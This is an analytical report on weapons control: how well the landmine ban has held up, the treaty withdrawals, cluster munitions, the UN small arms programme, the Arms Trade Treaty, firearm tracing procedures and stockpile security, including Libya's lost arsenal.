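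The figure for factory-made mines is the most useful one for judging the ban. It tripled between 2020 and 2024, reaching its highest level since 2011. During those years Russia invaded Ukraine and the civil war in Myanmar spread. Neither Russia nor Myanmar had ever joined the treaty.

The count also misses many people. The Monitor relies largely on public information and does no reporting from war zones. It recorded only 293 casualties for Ukraine in 2024, when large armies were fighting across some of the densest minefields in the world, so most injured soldiers must be missing. The count also depends heavily on the search for casualties. The 2025 figure for Myanmar rose from a preliminary 745 in June 2026 to 1,891 by November.

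Syria accounted for 587 of the 650 additional casualties in the latest worldwide increase. Its total rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as people returned home. Myanmar's total fell from 2,029 but was still the highest of any country for the third year in a row. Together, the two countries accounted for half of all recorded casualties in 2025, and neither belongs to the treaty.

Members have made slow progress in clearing mines. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), 31 of them have finished clearing their land since 1999, most recently Oman. More than half of the affected members reduced the area they still had to clear in 2024. But the members missed their own target of finishing everywhere by 2025, and the amount of land they cleared or declared safe fell that year, as MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) notes. The treaty has removed a danger from many places where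 the fighting was over, but it has done little for people in the places where armies are laying mines today.

### Why five members left

No country had left the treaty before Russia's neighbours did. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they could use. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April. After votes in their parliaments, the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

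Some of the departing states' own commanders had recently advised against leaving. Latvia's armed forces studied withdrawal in January 2024 and opposed it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines were only a small addition to other barriers, did little against armoured infantry, and would need soldiers to watch them day and night in peacetime. He said more modern weapons could achieve the same effect or a greater one. In December 2024 the Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need for us to withdraw". Finland's defence forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard mines as a critical capability. The Finnish government reviewed the question again before its decision, but kept the findings secret.

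The Estonian ministry changed course only three months after Merilo's testimony. The usefulness of mines on the battlefield can hardly have changed much in that time, but doubts about American protection had grown, and leaving the treaty was an easy way to show Russia, and voters, that the country would fight. The ministers may also have wanted to keep their options open for a war years later, whereas Merilo had spoken of what Estonia needed at the time. The Finnish prime minister made this point when he said that Finland faced no immediate military threat and wanted to prepare for changes.

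The treaty's rules gave the five states a reason to leave early. Because a member cannot leave during a war, a government that fears an invasion may leave over a threat that never materialises. An easier exit might have kept the five in the treaty longer, but the treaty would then have offered less protection if war had come.

Landmine Monitor describes the other members' public reaction to the withdrawals and other breaches as "relatively muted". All 27 European Union members had belonged to the treaty, as had every NATO country except the United States. Now 22 EU members and 26 NATO countries belong. Much of the theory about norms depends on governments caring what their peers think, but for a Baltic government in 2025, the allies whose opinion counted most were also the ones it wanted to reassure that it could defend itself.

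New production is likely to follow. Poland and Finland plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Common Dreams reports that Poland wants some of them to defend its eastern border and may export others to Ukraine. If these plans go ahead, they will revive the European market for the weapon and undo part of what the treaty achieved by removing buyers.

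### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was still a member of the treaty when Russia invaded, so it could not leave as its neighbours did. Any notice of withdrawal would take effect only after the war. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Global Rift.

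The legal objection to suspending the treaty is strong. General treaty law sometimes lets a state suspend its obligations after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw, but the drafters of this treaty plainly foresaw war, since they wrote a rule about withdrawing during one. If a government could suspend the treaty whenever an enemy attacked, the ban would apply only to countries with no reason to use landmines.

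Ukraine's practical case is easier to sympathise with. It is bound by a rule that its invader never accepted, and any mines it lays in breach of that rule are on its own territory. The treaty makes no exception for this because it is based on the harm mines do to civilians, whichever side lays them. Ukrainian farmers will have to live with Ukrainian mines as well as Russian ones, although American mines should become harmless within weeks if they work as designed.

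Ukraine was already in breach of the treaty when Russia invaded, because it had not destroyed its stockpile by the June 2010 deadline. Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition reported growing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, on an unclear scale, and that companies and individuals there were making them. The next edition found that Ukraine had used them, according to ABC News. *Clearing the Mines 2025*, another yearly survey, treats both Ukraine's use of mines and its suspension of the treaty as grave breaches, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

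### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, bomb or missile that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives. Some fail to go off and lie on the ground like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons. It came out of a campaign much like the one against landmines, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of it too. This makes it a useful second case, with fewer members and a shorter history than the landmine ban. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) counts 124 states that have adopted the convention, including some that signed but never ratified it.

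The results are similar for cluster munitions. Russia used them in Ukraine from the start of the invasion, and Ukraine, which never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, used them as well. The United States began sending Ukraine its own in July 2023, explaining that Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. Several allies that belonged to the convention said they disagreed, but none stopped the deliveries. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, giving the same reason it soon gave for leaving the landmine ban. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports new threats of procurement and proliferation since then.

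During the war with Iran, however, the United States condemned cluster munitions as inherently indiscriminate, which is the view behind the convention it rejects. *Iran Unlawful Cluster Munition Strikes on Israel* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) documents that Iran fired missiles with cluster warheads at populated areas of Israel in March 2026. On 17 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called this use "reckless" and the weapon "inherently indiscriminate". The United States keeps cluster munitions and had recently supplied them to Ukraine.

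Human Rights Watch thinks the remark could reflect a change in how the American military sees the weapon. A simpler reading is that Cooper wanted to criticise an enemy and used the most damaging words available. Even then, the words were damaging only because the campaign had given cluster munitions a bad name. Outsiders will use that stigma against others while refusing to be restrained by it themselves.

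### Was the damage limited to Russia's neighbours?

Defenders of the landmine ban can argue that it has weakened only where a hostile neighbour outside the treaty posed a threat. The formal withdrawals fit this argument very well. All five countries that left border Russia, two of them at the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and no member in Africa, Latin America or the Pacific has followed them. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined as the five were leaving, bringing the total to 162 members. They were the first new members since 2017, although neither Pacific island state had an army that wanted mines.

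Lebanon joined even though it borders Israel and Syria, which are both outside the treaty, and had recently been at war with Israel. It has a great deal of contaminated land and needs foreign help to clear it, so it may have had more to gain from joining than from keeping the right to lay mines. Norway borders Russia and belongs to NATO, like the countries that left, but has stayed in. Bangladesh and Thailand have also stayed in, though they border Myanmar, which lays more mines than almost anyone. A threatening neighbour makes withdrawal more likely, but most governments in that position have kept to the ban.

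The argument is too strong, because the damage extends beyond such places. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it, and the 2026 survey found evidence of mine use there but did not establish who was responsible. The United States has no hostile neighbour, and its 2025 policy cites a dangerous world in general. Armed groups that the treaty does not bind have also laid new mines in several African member states.

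The norm has weakened, but it still holds for most governments, including some that have reason to fear a neighbour. The 2026 survey found no new mine use in any of the five countries that left, so their withdrawal has not so far led them to lay mines. If one of them began laying mines in peacetime, that would damage the norm more than its withdrawal did.

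## Small arms: the UN programme, and marking and tracing

The landmine campaign asked governments to give up a weapon completely, and most did. A similar request about guns would have failed, because armies and police forces everywhere carry them, and in many countries hunters, farmers and sport shooters own them legally. When governments took up small arms at the United Nations in the late 1990s, they had the narrower aim of keeping legally held guns out of illegal hands.

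### Why there was no ban

Governments disagreed even about this aim. Some argued that most illicit guns start out as legal ones, so rules on the illegal trade had to cover the legal trade too. Others saw making, buying and selling guns as essential to their national defence and resisted any limit, according to Small Arms Survey (2002), the yearbook of a research institute in Geneva. The objectors won a concession months before the main conference, when delegates agreed to affirm the right of states to import, produce and keep arms.

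The legal trade is also a large business, whereas the makers of anti-personnel mines had no comparable market to defend. *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that Brazil declared exports of 3.1 million small arms between 2019 and 2024, and Türkiye 2.7 million. Some major exporters declare none of their exports.

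The number of guns already in circulation is uncertain. A UN official told the Security Council in November 2025 that there were more than one billion firearms in the world, according to allAfrica (2025). In 2001 the UN estimated that there were 500 million small arms and light weapons, 40 to 60 per cent of them illicit. Both figures are too rough to show that the number has doubled. Official registers don't show this either, because many states lack usable data on registered weapons.

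Gun owners had an organised lobby, which mine users never had. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun owners' group, worked closely with the US delegation in 2001, which included some NRA members. The International Action Network on Small Arms, a coalition of about 300 groups that had modelled itself on the landmine campaign, opposed the NRA, but the NRA had more influence on the one government that was prepared to block the text.

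The choice of forum also helped the objectors. The Mine Ban Treaty's supporters had succeeded by negotiating outside the UN, which alarmed UN officials and governments that relied on the UN. Those officials and governments wanted to keep talks on small arms inside the UN, where delegates sought consensus. Some supporters of gun control had doubts about a UN conference because of this search for consensus.

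### What the United States blocked in 2001

The conference opened in New York on 9 July 2001. That day, John Bolton, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, said the United States would not accept limits on legal trade and manufacture, a ban on civilian possession, a rule that only governments could receive arms, a compulsory review conference, or the promotion of campaigning that did not reflect the views of all member states (International Information Programs 2001). The last objection puzzled delegates because nobody had objected to that paragraph of the draft during the preparations.

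Experienced diplomats guessed correctly that the threat over the review conference was a bargaining chip. The United States dropped the threat in the final hours but would not give way on civilian possession or on supplying arms to non-state actors. African delegations, whose region had suffered most from these weapons, insisted on including both issues until about six in the morning on 21 July. They agreed to drop them if the conference president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, would say publicly what had happened. Reyes expressed disappointment that the conference had failed on both points "due to the concerns of one State".

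The United States defended civilian possession by citing the constitutional right to bear arms. *UN Conference Closes After Marathon Negotiations* (2001), a report by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, described the draft as an order to restrict all civilian gun ownership, which overstates it. Small Arms Survey describes the disputed issue as national regulation of civilians who own military weapons. The argument about non-state actors was more serious. Whitehair explains in *UN Small Arms Conference Approves Modest Plan* that the United States wanted governments to remain free to arm rebel groups that were defending themselves. Such a group might be resisting a massacre, but every government that arms rebels thinks its own deserve the weapons, and nobody can reliably get the rifles back afterwards.

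The United States took most of the blame, but other states also objected to parts of the programme. China and several others rejected any mention of human rights violations, and the final text has none. Arab states disliked the passages on transparency. According to Small Arms Survey, many delegations were content to stay silent on the two American objections and hide behind them. Without the United States, the programme would probably have set tighter limits on guns for rebels and civilians, but perhaps not by as much as critics supposed.

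The final Programme of Action encourages states to control exports and arms brokers, make unlicensed production and trade a crime, ensure that manufacturers mark their guns, and help one another trace them. It has no enforcement mechanism and does not define small arms. Human Rights Watch called it a "Program of Inaction". At the first review conference, in 2006, the United States refused any reference to ammunition, civilian possession or transfers to non-state actors, according to the Arms Control Association. The conference ended without an agreed document.

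Yet the veto was partly a matter of custom. Under the 2001 rules of procedure, delegates were to seek consensus but could vote after a delay of 48 hours. States have since voted at several of the programme's meetings, most recently at the ninth biennial meeting in June 2026 (United Nations, 2026, automatic transcript). The United States asked for separate votes on three paragraphs, about foreign assistance, hiring on merit and the transfer of technology. Iran wanted separate votes on two others. The meeting refused by 94 votes to 3, with 24 abstentions, and then adopted the whole text by 128 to 1, with one abstention. The United States dissociated itself from at least a dozen paragraphs.

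Delegates in 2001 could also have held a vote, but they judged that an imperfect programme with the United States was better than a failed conference. That judgement was hard to fault at the time. Less was at stake in the 2026 vote because the programme already existed and the dispute was over a few paragraphs in a progress document.

### What the Arms Trade Treaty added

The 2001 programme contained no agreed criteria for deciding when an arms export was too dangerous. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 introduced criteria that legally bind its members. A member must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, it must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law and consider the risk of diversion. The export rules also cover ammunition. Members must keep records for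 at least ten years and report their imports and exports annually.

The United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, are outside the treaty and have no obligations under it. China's accession in 2020 is more surprising, because in 2001 it refused to allow the words "human rights" in a non-binding document. However, the treaty leaves each exporter to assess the risk for itself. China accepted a duty to make that assessment, but no other member can overrule its conclusion.

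Reporting under the treaty is patchy. By late August 2026, its 118 members had filed 70 annual reports for 2025 and 81 for 2023, according to the ATT Secretariat (2026), the treaty's administrative office. Late filing may explain some of the difference. Giezendanner and colleagues found that members had kept 31 per cent of the 2024 reports from the public, and that 16 members had never published an annual report.

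The biggest gap in the worldwide reporting systems is that none of them records refused sales. A treaty like this works when a government turns down a sale it would otherwise have approved. Some national and regional reports include refusals, but elsewhere outsiders can see only the sales that went ahead, so they can't tell whether the treaty prevented any.

### How a trace works

The Arms Trade Treaty and the export rules in the Programme of Action are meant to prevent diversion, and tracing starts after they have failed. The tracing procedure comes from the International Tracing Instrument of 2005, which Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* explains clause by clause.

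Suppose police seize a rifle from a gang. Before requesting a trace, they must decide that the rifle is illicit on one of the instrument's five grounds, for example that it is illegal under local law or that somebody moved it across a border without a licence. The government that receives the request can ask for more information but cannot challenge this decision. Otherwise, a government that wanted to avoid embarrassment could dispute the rifle's status indefinitely.

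Next, the police identify the weapon. They look for markings like those on the rifle that killed President Kennedy in 1963: the words "MADE ITALY", the calibre, the year 1940 and the serial number C2766. They need the maker and model as well as the serial number, because two factories may have used the same number. Identifying the maker and model can be difficult when factories in several countries have produced nearly identical rifles. If the police name the wrong factory, the request goes to a government that has no record of the weapon.

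Each country is supposed to have a national contact point for these requests. The contact point in the country where police found the rifle writes to its counterpart in the country of manufacture. It gives the rifle's marks, type and calibre, the reason the rifle is illicit and the intended use of the information. Officials in the country of manufacture check the factory's records and find, say, that the rifle was in a batch sold to another country's interior ministry. The police then send a second request to that country. Its records show that the rifle arrived and went to a provincial police armoury, and they list no later sale, loss or transfer.

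The rifle was probably diverted from the armoury. The trace does not show who took or bought it, and the negotiators left the last holder out of their definition of tracing because they thought this person might be found only in exceptional cases. Detectives have to identify these people by other means, but they can start at the armoury. If other rifles from the same armoury turn up, they also know that the first was not an isolated theft.

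### The rules on marks and records

A trace like this depends on marks and paperwork that somebody made years earlier. The instrument sets these minimum standards:

| Subject | What states agreed |
|---|---|
| New weapons | A unique mark, normally with the maker, the country and a serial number, on a part the weapon cannot work without |
| Imported weapons | The importing country and, where possible, the year, but only "to the extent possible" |
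| Weapons that governments already hold | "Duly marked", which need not meet the standard for new weapons |
| Seized weapons | Destruction, or a unique mark and an entry in the records |
| Factory records | At least 30 years |
| All other records, including imports and exports | At least 20 years |

The weak rule on imports matters because an import mark would have let the police in the example skip the factory and write directly to the country that last bought the rifle. The UN Firearms Protocol, a binding treaty against gun trafficking that governments adopted in 2001, makes import marks compulsory. Many states resisted the same rule in 2005 because they worried about the cost.

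The standard for existing government weapons is low too, although leaks from these stocks are a major source of guns for wars and the black market. An unmarked rifle becomes untraceable as soon as it leaves the armoury. A rifle can also easily outlast the minimum period for keeping its records. If Italy had exported the Kennedy rifle in the year it was made, a 20-year export record would have expired three years before the assassination. The instrument asks states to keep records indefinitely if they can, but export records from 2006, the first full year after its adoption, reach the 20-year minimum in 2026.

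A government may also refuse to answer on the grounds that a reply would compromise a criminal investigation, break confidentiality laws or harm national security. It must give its reasons, and the country that asked may question them. These grounds are broad enough for a government to hide an embarrassing sale, though at least the country that asked will know it refused.

### Why the instrument is not law and leaves out ammunition

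Supporters of a binding treaty on tracing far outnumbered its opponents. They included the European Union, Latin America, the Caribbean and sub-Saharan Africa. The United States opposed it from the start, and Egypt, Israel and Japan leaned against it. On 17 June 2005, the last day of the talks, most of the hard questions were still unresolved. Late that evening, the supporters accepted a political text instead of a treaty to save what they had negotiated.

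The case for accepting a political text instead of a binding treaty is stronger than it looks. A ban on mines does some good in every country that joins, whatever its neighbours do, because that country's own army stops laying them. A trace, by contrast, has to pass through every country that handled the weapon, and it stops at the first government that will not search its files. A binding treaty without the United States might have had stricter marking rules but produced no answers to requests to trace American guns. The political text applied at once to every UN member, including all the producers, as its defenders argued at the time.

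This argument assumes that governments that join the agreement will answer tracing requests, and the 2005 text gives them several ways to avoid doing so. Still, the argument gives a reason to accept weaker terms for tracing, and that reason would not have applied to the landmine ban.

The United States and the European Union also argued over ammunition. American negotiators said the mandate mentioned only small arms and light weapons. The Europeans replied that the term had always included ammunition. The United States prevailed, and the working group recommended a separate UN process for ammunition. That process led in 2023 to a global framework on managing ammunition, which is not legally binding either.

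Leaving out ammunition deprived investigators of some of the most useful evidence. A rebel group can fight for years with rifles stolen a generation ago, and tracing those rifles may lead only to a government that no longer exists. But the group constantly needs new cartridges, so marks on recent ammunition can point to a supplier who is still active. Marking cartridges raises its own technical problems, which governments had not studied properly before the negotiations began.

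### What governments report

The fullest recent figures come from a presentation by the UN disarmament office at the June 2026 meeting, also in an automatic transcript by the United Nations (2026). They draw on what governments said about themselves:

- 69 states have procedures for tracing, and 54 cooperate with Interpol, the international police organisation.
- The number of tracing requests that states sent rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and the number they received rose by 200 per cent.
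- The share of requests that produced a match rose from 42 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025, but was as low as 6 per cent in some categories.
- The share of reporting states that mark government-owned weapons rose from 81 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2026.

The marking figure is the most encouraging, because unmarked state weapons were one of the gaps in the 2005 rules. The UN official presented it as a success for foreign aid, especially in Latin America and the Caribbean. The figure seems to count states rather than weapons, so the 89 per cent may include countries that have marked only part of their stock.

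The data also come from fewer states, as the number submitting national reports fell from 120 in 2018 to 83 in 2026. If the states that stopped reporting were also the ones with the worst records, the averages would improve without any change in practice. Only 22 countries provided data on tracing itself.

The figures on the growth in requests are incomplete. Requests sent grew fivefold, but requests received grew only threefold. Worldwide, the two totals should grow at the same rate, because each request one government sends should reach another. Some recipients must be missing from the data or not recording the requests they receive. The presentation also gave no totals, and a fivefold increase could mean very little if it began from a handful of requests.

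In an older analysis of data from 14 states, UN analysts found that the authorities had established a seized gun's illicit origin, or how it became illicit, in just 28 per cent of cases. The match rate of 47 per cent measures something different, because police do not send a tracing request about every gun they seize, so comparing the two figures can't show an improvement.

The UN uses the share of seized weapons whose origin has been established to judge progress towards its goal of reducing illicit arms flows by 2030. Giezendanner and colleagues object that this share measures how efficiently authorities trace guns, not how many are being trafficked. A country could trace every gun it seized while traffickers brought in twice as many guns as before.

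### Why traces fail

UNIDIR and Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that sends investigators to war zones to document weapons, examined the practical problems of tracing weapons. UNIDIR's *The International Tracing Instrument* (2018) lists wrongly identified weapons, missing marks, poor records, and agencies that do not share information. Some countries had never named a contact point, and others had one that did not function, so tracing requests to these countries were likely to go unanswered.

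Interpol already had a reference table for identifying firearms and a database of illicit ones, but experts who met in Geneva for the project thought that national authorities used them too little. Part of the remedy would therefore cost little, though the police officers who first handle a gun would still need training.

Governments have long known about these failures. UNIDIR compared the recommendations from five UN meetings between 2008 and 2016. All five called for help with marking and record-keeping, and four told states to set up and use contact points. In June 2026, states still most wanted help with marking, record-keeping and tracing. Politically binding promises don't necessarily fail, but governments faced no consequences for ignoring these, and some lacked the money to do better.

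Criminals also remove the marks. In a UN study of the problem, 90 per cent of the 38 states that answered a questionnaire had seized weapons with erased markings. Forensic laboratories can sometimes recover an erased number, which is one reason the 2005 instrument calls for marks that are recoverable as far as technology allows.

Newer designs also make guns harder to trace. The owner of a modular gun can exchange major parts, so one weapon may carry several serial numbers that do not match. Some states want manufacturers to designate a single part whose number identifies the weapon. Home-made guns may have no number at all. At a meeting in June 2026, the head of the UN disarmament office said that new technology was making tracing harder but could also improve marking (UNODA, 2026). An expert group that began work at the meeting will not meet formally again until 2028 and has until 2030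 to produce recommendations.

### Tracing in war zones

The 2005 instrument helps least in war zones, where tracing matters most. Only states can make requests under it, so a UN peacekeeping mission that finds a cache of rifles has no right to an answer, and the host country may have no functioning police to ask on its behalf. Governments can still choose to help, and the Security Council can order them to.

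Investigators have partly filled this gap. The Security Council appoints panels of experts to monitor its arms embargoes. The panels record weapons in the field and ask governments where the weapons came from. Conflict Armament Research does similar work through its iTrace project. The European Union has extended its funding for iTrace until 2029, which suggests that it finds the information useful.

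The panels' work on Yemen and Somalia is the best documented success in the recent UN evidence. According to Giezendanner and colleagues, the panels traced the origins of illicit transfers that had strengthened armed groups in Yemen and groups in Somalia that the UN lists as terrorist. The panels also reported in 2024 and 2025 that the shipments had grown more sophisticated, increasingly including parts and larger weapon systems as well as assault rifles and shoulder-fired missiles. Governments' own reports, which mostly cover legal sales, could not have shown this.

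But the same reports show that the groups went on receiving weapons even after investigators had established where they came from. Supplying arms to the listed groups in either country already breached an embargo, so ignorance of the rules is unlikely to have been the main problem. A panel can name a supplier, but it has no power to arrest anyone or stop a ship. If the supplier is a government that wants the group to have the weapons, tracing can only make it harder for that government to deny supplying them.

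Libya is a different kind of failure because the state itself collapsed in 2011. Its weapons spread to armed groups across the region and contributed to wars in Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso. Tracing can show that a rifle in Mali once belonged to Libya, which helps to explain the war. But by then there is no Libyan armoury left to secure, and there may be no official who can find the records.

### Has tracing reduced the supply of guns?

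Most of the available figures describe procedures. They show that more governments mark their weapons and send tracing requests, and that almost half of those requests now lead to a match. The June 2026 figures did not include how many traces led to a prosecution, or how many supply routes closed as a result. Some states at the meeting praised Interpol's joint police operations for dismantling trafficking networks. These operations combine tracing with surveillance, border checks and shared intelligence, so it is difficult to tell how much tracing contributed.

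Diversion would be the most direct thing to measure, but 54 per cent of the states that reported in 2026 either did not collect data on it or kept the data secret. Of the 153 states that reported at least once between 2014 and 2024, 47 said they collected information on diversion from international transfers, and only four gave details. Some governments do not know how many guns they have lost, and others presumably do not want to disclose the number.

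No reliable baseline exists either. Around 2000, estimates of the illicit trade in small arms ranged from 10 to 50 per cent of the value of the whole trade, and few researchers now offer any estimate. Even a large reduction since 2001 could therefore have gone unnoticed.

The limited evidence on access and harm is discouraging. Embargo violations are routine. Gangs in Haiti have used weapons from a pool of 270,000 to 500,000 small arms to massacre civilians and control territory, and Caribbean governments complain that guns keep arriving from legal markets abroad. These problems might have been worse without the UN programme, but nobody has shown this.

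Tracing probably does more good in ordinary policing than in war. Police who discover that several crime guns came from one shop or armoury can act on it, because the suspects can be taken to court. This requires a government that wants to know where the guns came from and can act on what it learns, and the countries with the worst gun violence often lack one. Giezendanner and colleagues recommend that the UN start tracking how governments use the information they share and what effect it has.

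## Stockpile rules for mines, rifles and shoulder-fired missiles

Tracing starts after a weapon has gone missing, but governments can act sooner by destroying the weapons they do not need and guarding the ones they keep. Destruction is safer because nobody can steal or sell a destroyed weapon, but the owner has to be willing to give it up. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty agreed to destroy nearly all their anti-personnel mines. No army will do the same with its rifles, so the rules on small arms mainly cover storage. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles worried the major powers far more than rifles did, and governments have tried to control them through a combination of export controls, better storage and destruction.

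### How 94 countries destroyed their mines

A country that joins the Mine Ban Treaty has four years to destroy its stockpile. By late 2025, 94 members had declared that they had finished, and together they had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor. Another 67 had never owned any, except in some cases for training. Only Greece and Ukraine were known to have stocks left to destroy.

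Wareham (2025), in *Statement on Stockpile Destruction and Mines Retained to the Mine Ban Treaty*, told a meeting of members for Human Rights Watch that compliance had "generally been excellent" and that every mine destroyed was "a life or limb saved". The praise for compliance is fair, but the second claim cannot be literally true. Mines and other explosive remnants caused about 166,000 recorded casualties between 1999 and 2024. Even if the true number was several times higher, most of the 55 million mines destroyed would never have hurt anybody, and many would have rusted in storage.

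Destroying the stockpiles was manageable partly because mines are physical objects that an army can count. An army that has stopped buying mines has a fixed number to destroy and can tell when it has finished. These governments had also already decided to give up their mines, so nobody had to search their depots or take the mines by force.

Greece was willing to dispose of its landmine stockpile but lacked the means. Its deadline was March 2008, and by the end of 2024 it had disposed of more than four-fifths of its original 1.6 million mines. It was relying on a Croatian company, hired in 2023, to dispose of the rest, but the work stopped at the start of 2025 while the company improved its plant.

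Ukraine has destroyed 3.4 million mines, slightly more than half its stock, but has reported the same remaining total since 2020. It promises to destroy the rest once the war is over and it has recovered its territory. Some of the mines may be in depots that Russia has bombed or occupied, so the government may not know how many it still has. Ukraine also has little reason to hurry because it has begun to use mines against the Russian invasion.

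### Who checks the declarations

No inspector visits the depots, so the main outside check on members' yearly reports is Landmine Monitor, an NGO publication that compares them with earlier reports and other public information. Landmine Monitor states that it is not "a formal inspection regime". The 55 million figure is therefore the sum of what governments have declared.

The comparison turns up discrepancies. Sri Lanka reported 7,339 training mines in 2023 and then used 2,304, which should have left 5,035, but its next report listed 6,121. Marks on the weapons can also expose a false claim. Iran, which is outside the treaty, said it had stopped exporting mines in 1997. A few years later, deminers in Afghanistan dug up hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000.

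A member that hid some mines and never used them would probably not be caught. But mines are useful to an army only when it lays them, and then deminers, journalists or victims are likely to find them. The lack of inspectors therefore matters less than it would for a weapon that gives its owner power even when unused, such as a nuclear bomb.

The treaty lets members keep some mines for training, and this exception has caused a smaller problem. Under it, 62 members keep about 110,000 mines, or 0.2 per cent of the number destroyed. Several governments said in 1997 that one or two thousand each would be enough, but 15 members keep more than 2,000. Bangladesh keeps 12,050 and last reported using any in 2013. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines argues that keeping mines for years without using them could amount to stockpiling.

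Finland kept the most mines, 15,509, and used 82 of them in 2024. At that rate they would have lasted almost 190 years. Finland has since left the treaty and can now use the mines as it chooses, though 15,000 would cover only a small part of its border with Russia.

### The stocks that remain

Most of the world's remaining anti-personnel mines belong to a few countries outside the treaty. Landmine Monitor's figures for the largest known stocks, together with the two members in breach, are:

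| Country | Mines in stock | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 26.5 million | Outside |
| Pakistan | 6 million (estimate) | Outside |
| India | 4 to 5 million (estimate) | Outside |
| China | Less than 5 million (its own figure) | Outside |
| Ukraine | 3.4 million | Member, missed its 2010 deadline |
| United States | 3 million | Outside |
| Greece | 0.26 million | Member, missed its 2008 deadline |

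In 1999 Landmine Monitor estimated that countries outside the treaty had about 160 million mines. It now estimates that the total may be below 50 million. More than 100 million of the reduction comes from replacing the old estimate for China with China's own figure, so the drop is not strong evidence that the ban influenced countries that never joined. Nobody outside China knows how many mines it ever had or how it counted them. It may, for example, have counted a container full of scatterable mines as one mine.

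Russia, China, the United States and several other countries outside the treaty destroy old mines as part of ordinary ammunition management, but they remain free to replace them.

An army that keeps a stockpile instead of destroying it can also end up arming its enemies. Between January 2022 and September 2025, armed groups in Myanmar captured anti-personnel mines from the army on more than 60 occasions, according to a count from media reports that Landmine Monitor cites.

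### Guarding rifles and ammunition

A government can protect the weapons it wants to keep through physical security and inventory control. Physical security means strong buildings, locks, fences and guards. Inventory control means recording every serial number, requiring a signature whenever somebody takes a weapon out, and counting the weapons regularly. Officers who count the rifles every month know roughly when one disappeared and who had the keys, but if they count only every five years, they may learn only that it is gone.

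Ammunition needs more care because it can explode. Depot managers have to limit how much they keep in one building, separate types that are dangerous together, and keep a safe distance between the depot and homes. They also have to check the condition of old stock.

These measures are in the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2023. The UN General Assembly's *Open-ended working group to elaborate a set of political commitments* (2023) sets out the framework's 15 voluntary objectives. They cover cartridges as well as the largest shells, and partly fill the gap governments left by excluding ammunition from the tracing rules in 2005. Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from the framework.

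The framework addresses both accidental explosions and diversion. Governments have an interest in preventing explosions, which can destroy their own towns and ammunition their armies need. Diversion often harms a neighbouring country instead, and the framework's language on it is more cautious. Governments should refuse to supply "non-State actors engaged in criminal and terrorist activities", but only where this is consistent with national law. This leaves them free to arm rebels they approve of, which African delegations tried and failed to prevent in 2001.

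A voluntary text can become the basis for binding rules. The European Union told the United Nations meeting on small arms in June 2026 that its members must now refuse any arms export that would conflict with their commitments under the framework. Under EU guidance, licensing officials should also consider how well a buyer protects its depots, although buyers assess this themselves. States are due to hold their first full meeting on the framework in 2027, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management*, so it is too early to say how many governments have changed their practice.

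Governments also destroy guns, but on a small scale. In reports covering 2024 and 2025, 41 states said they were destroying more than 200,000 weapons a year in total. Over the same period, 52 states collected more than 464,000 weapons and recorded or destroyed over 70 per cent of them. That share includes guns that were recorded but not destroyed, and the remaining weapons may have been neither.

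Brazil alone declared exports of about half a million small arms a year between 2019 and 2024, more than twice the number that all 41 states together destroyed. Destroying a surplus rifle still has some value, because that rifle can no longer leak from its armoury. But the world's total supply of guns is not shrinking, unlike the supply of mines after most countries had stopped making them.

### What happened when Libya lost its depots

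Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya had one of the largest and most varied arsenals in Africa, which it used partly to arm foreign governments and rebels. In 2011 it lost control of much of this arsenal during an uprising and a NATO-led intervention. Conflict Armament Research's *Investigating Cross-border Weapon Transfers in the Sahel* (2016) estimates that more than 100 militias, with about 125,000 fighters, later controlled territory and weapons in Libya.

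Weapons began leaving Libya soon after fighting started in February 2011. Algeria reported its first seizure of Libyan weapons that April, according to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Tuareg soldiers who had served in the Libyan army took looted weapons home to Mali and helped start the 2012 rebellion there. UN experts later investigated alleged transfers to 14 countries, according to the Associated Press article *UN experts say Libyan arms are fueling conflicts*.

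Investigators had no list of what had been in the Libyan depots, so they looked for matching marks on weapons. Conflict Armament Research found three shoulder-fired missiles from the same production lot, one each in southern Libya, northern Mali and Lebanon, where the authorities had seized it on its way to Syria. It also found Polish rifles from a single 1976 series in Libya, Mali and the Central African Republic. Poland had sold that type, with Arabic markings, to only five countries, including Libya but not Mali or the Central African Republic. The match makes a Libyan origin likely for the rifles but does not prove it, because the factory may have divided the series among several buyers.

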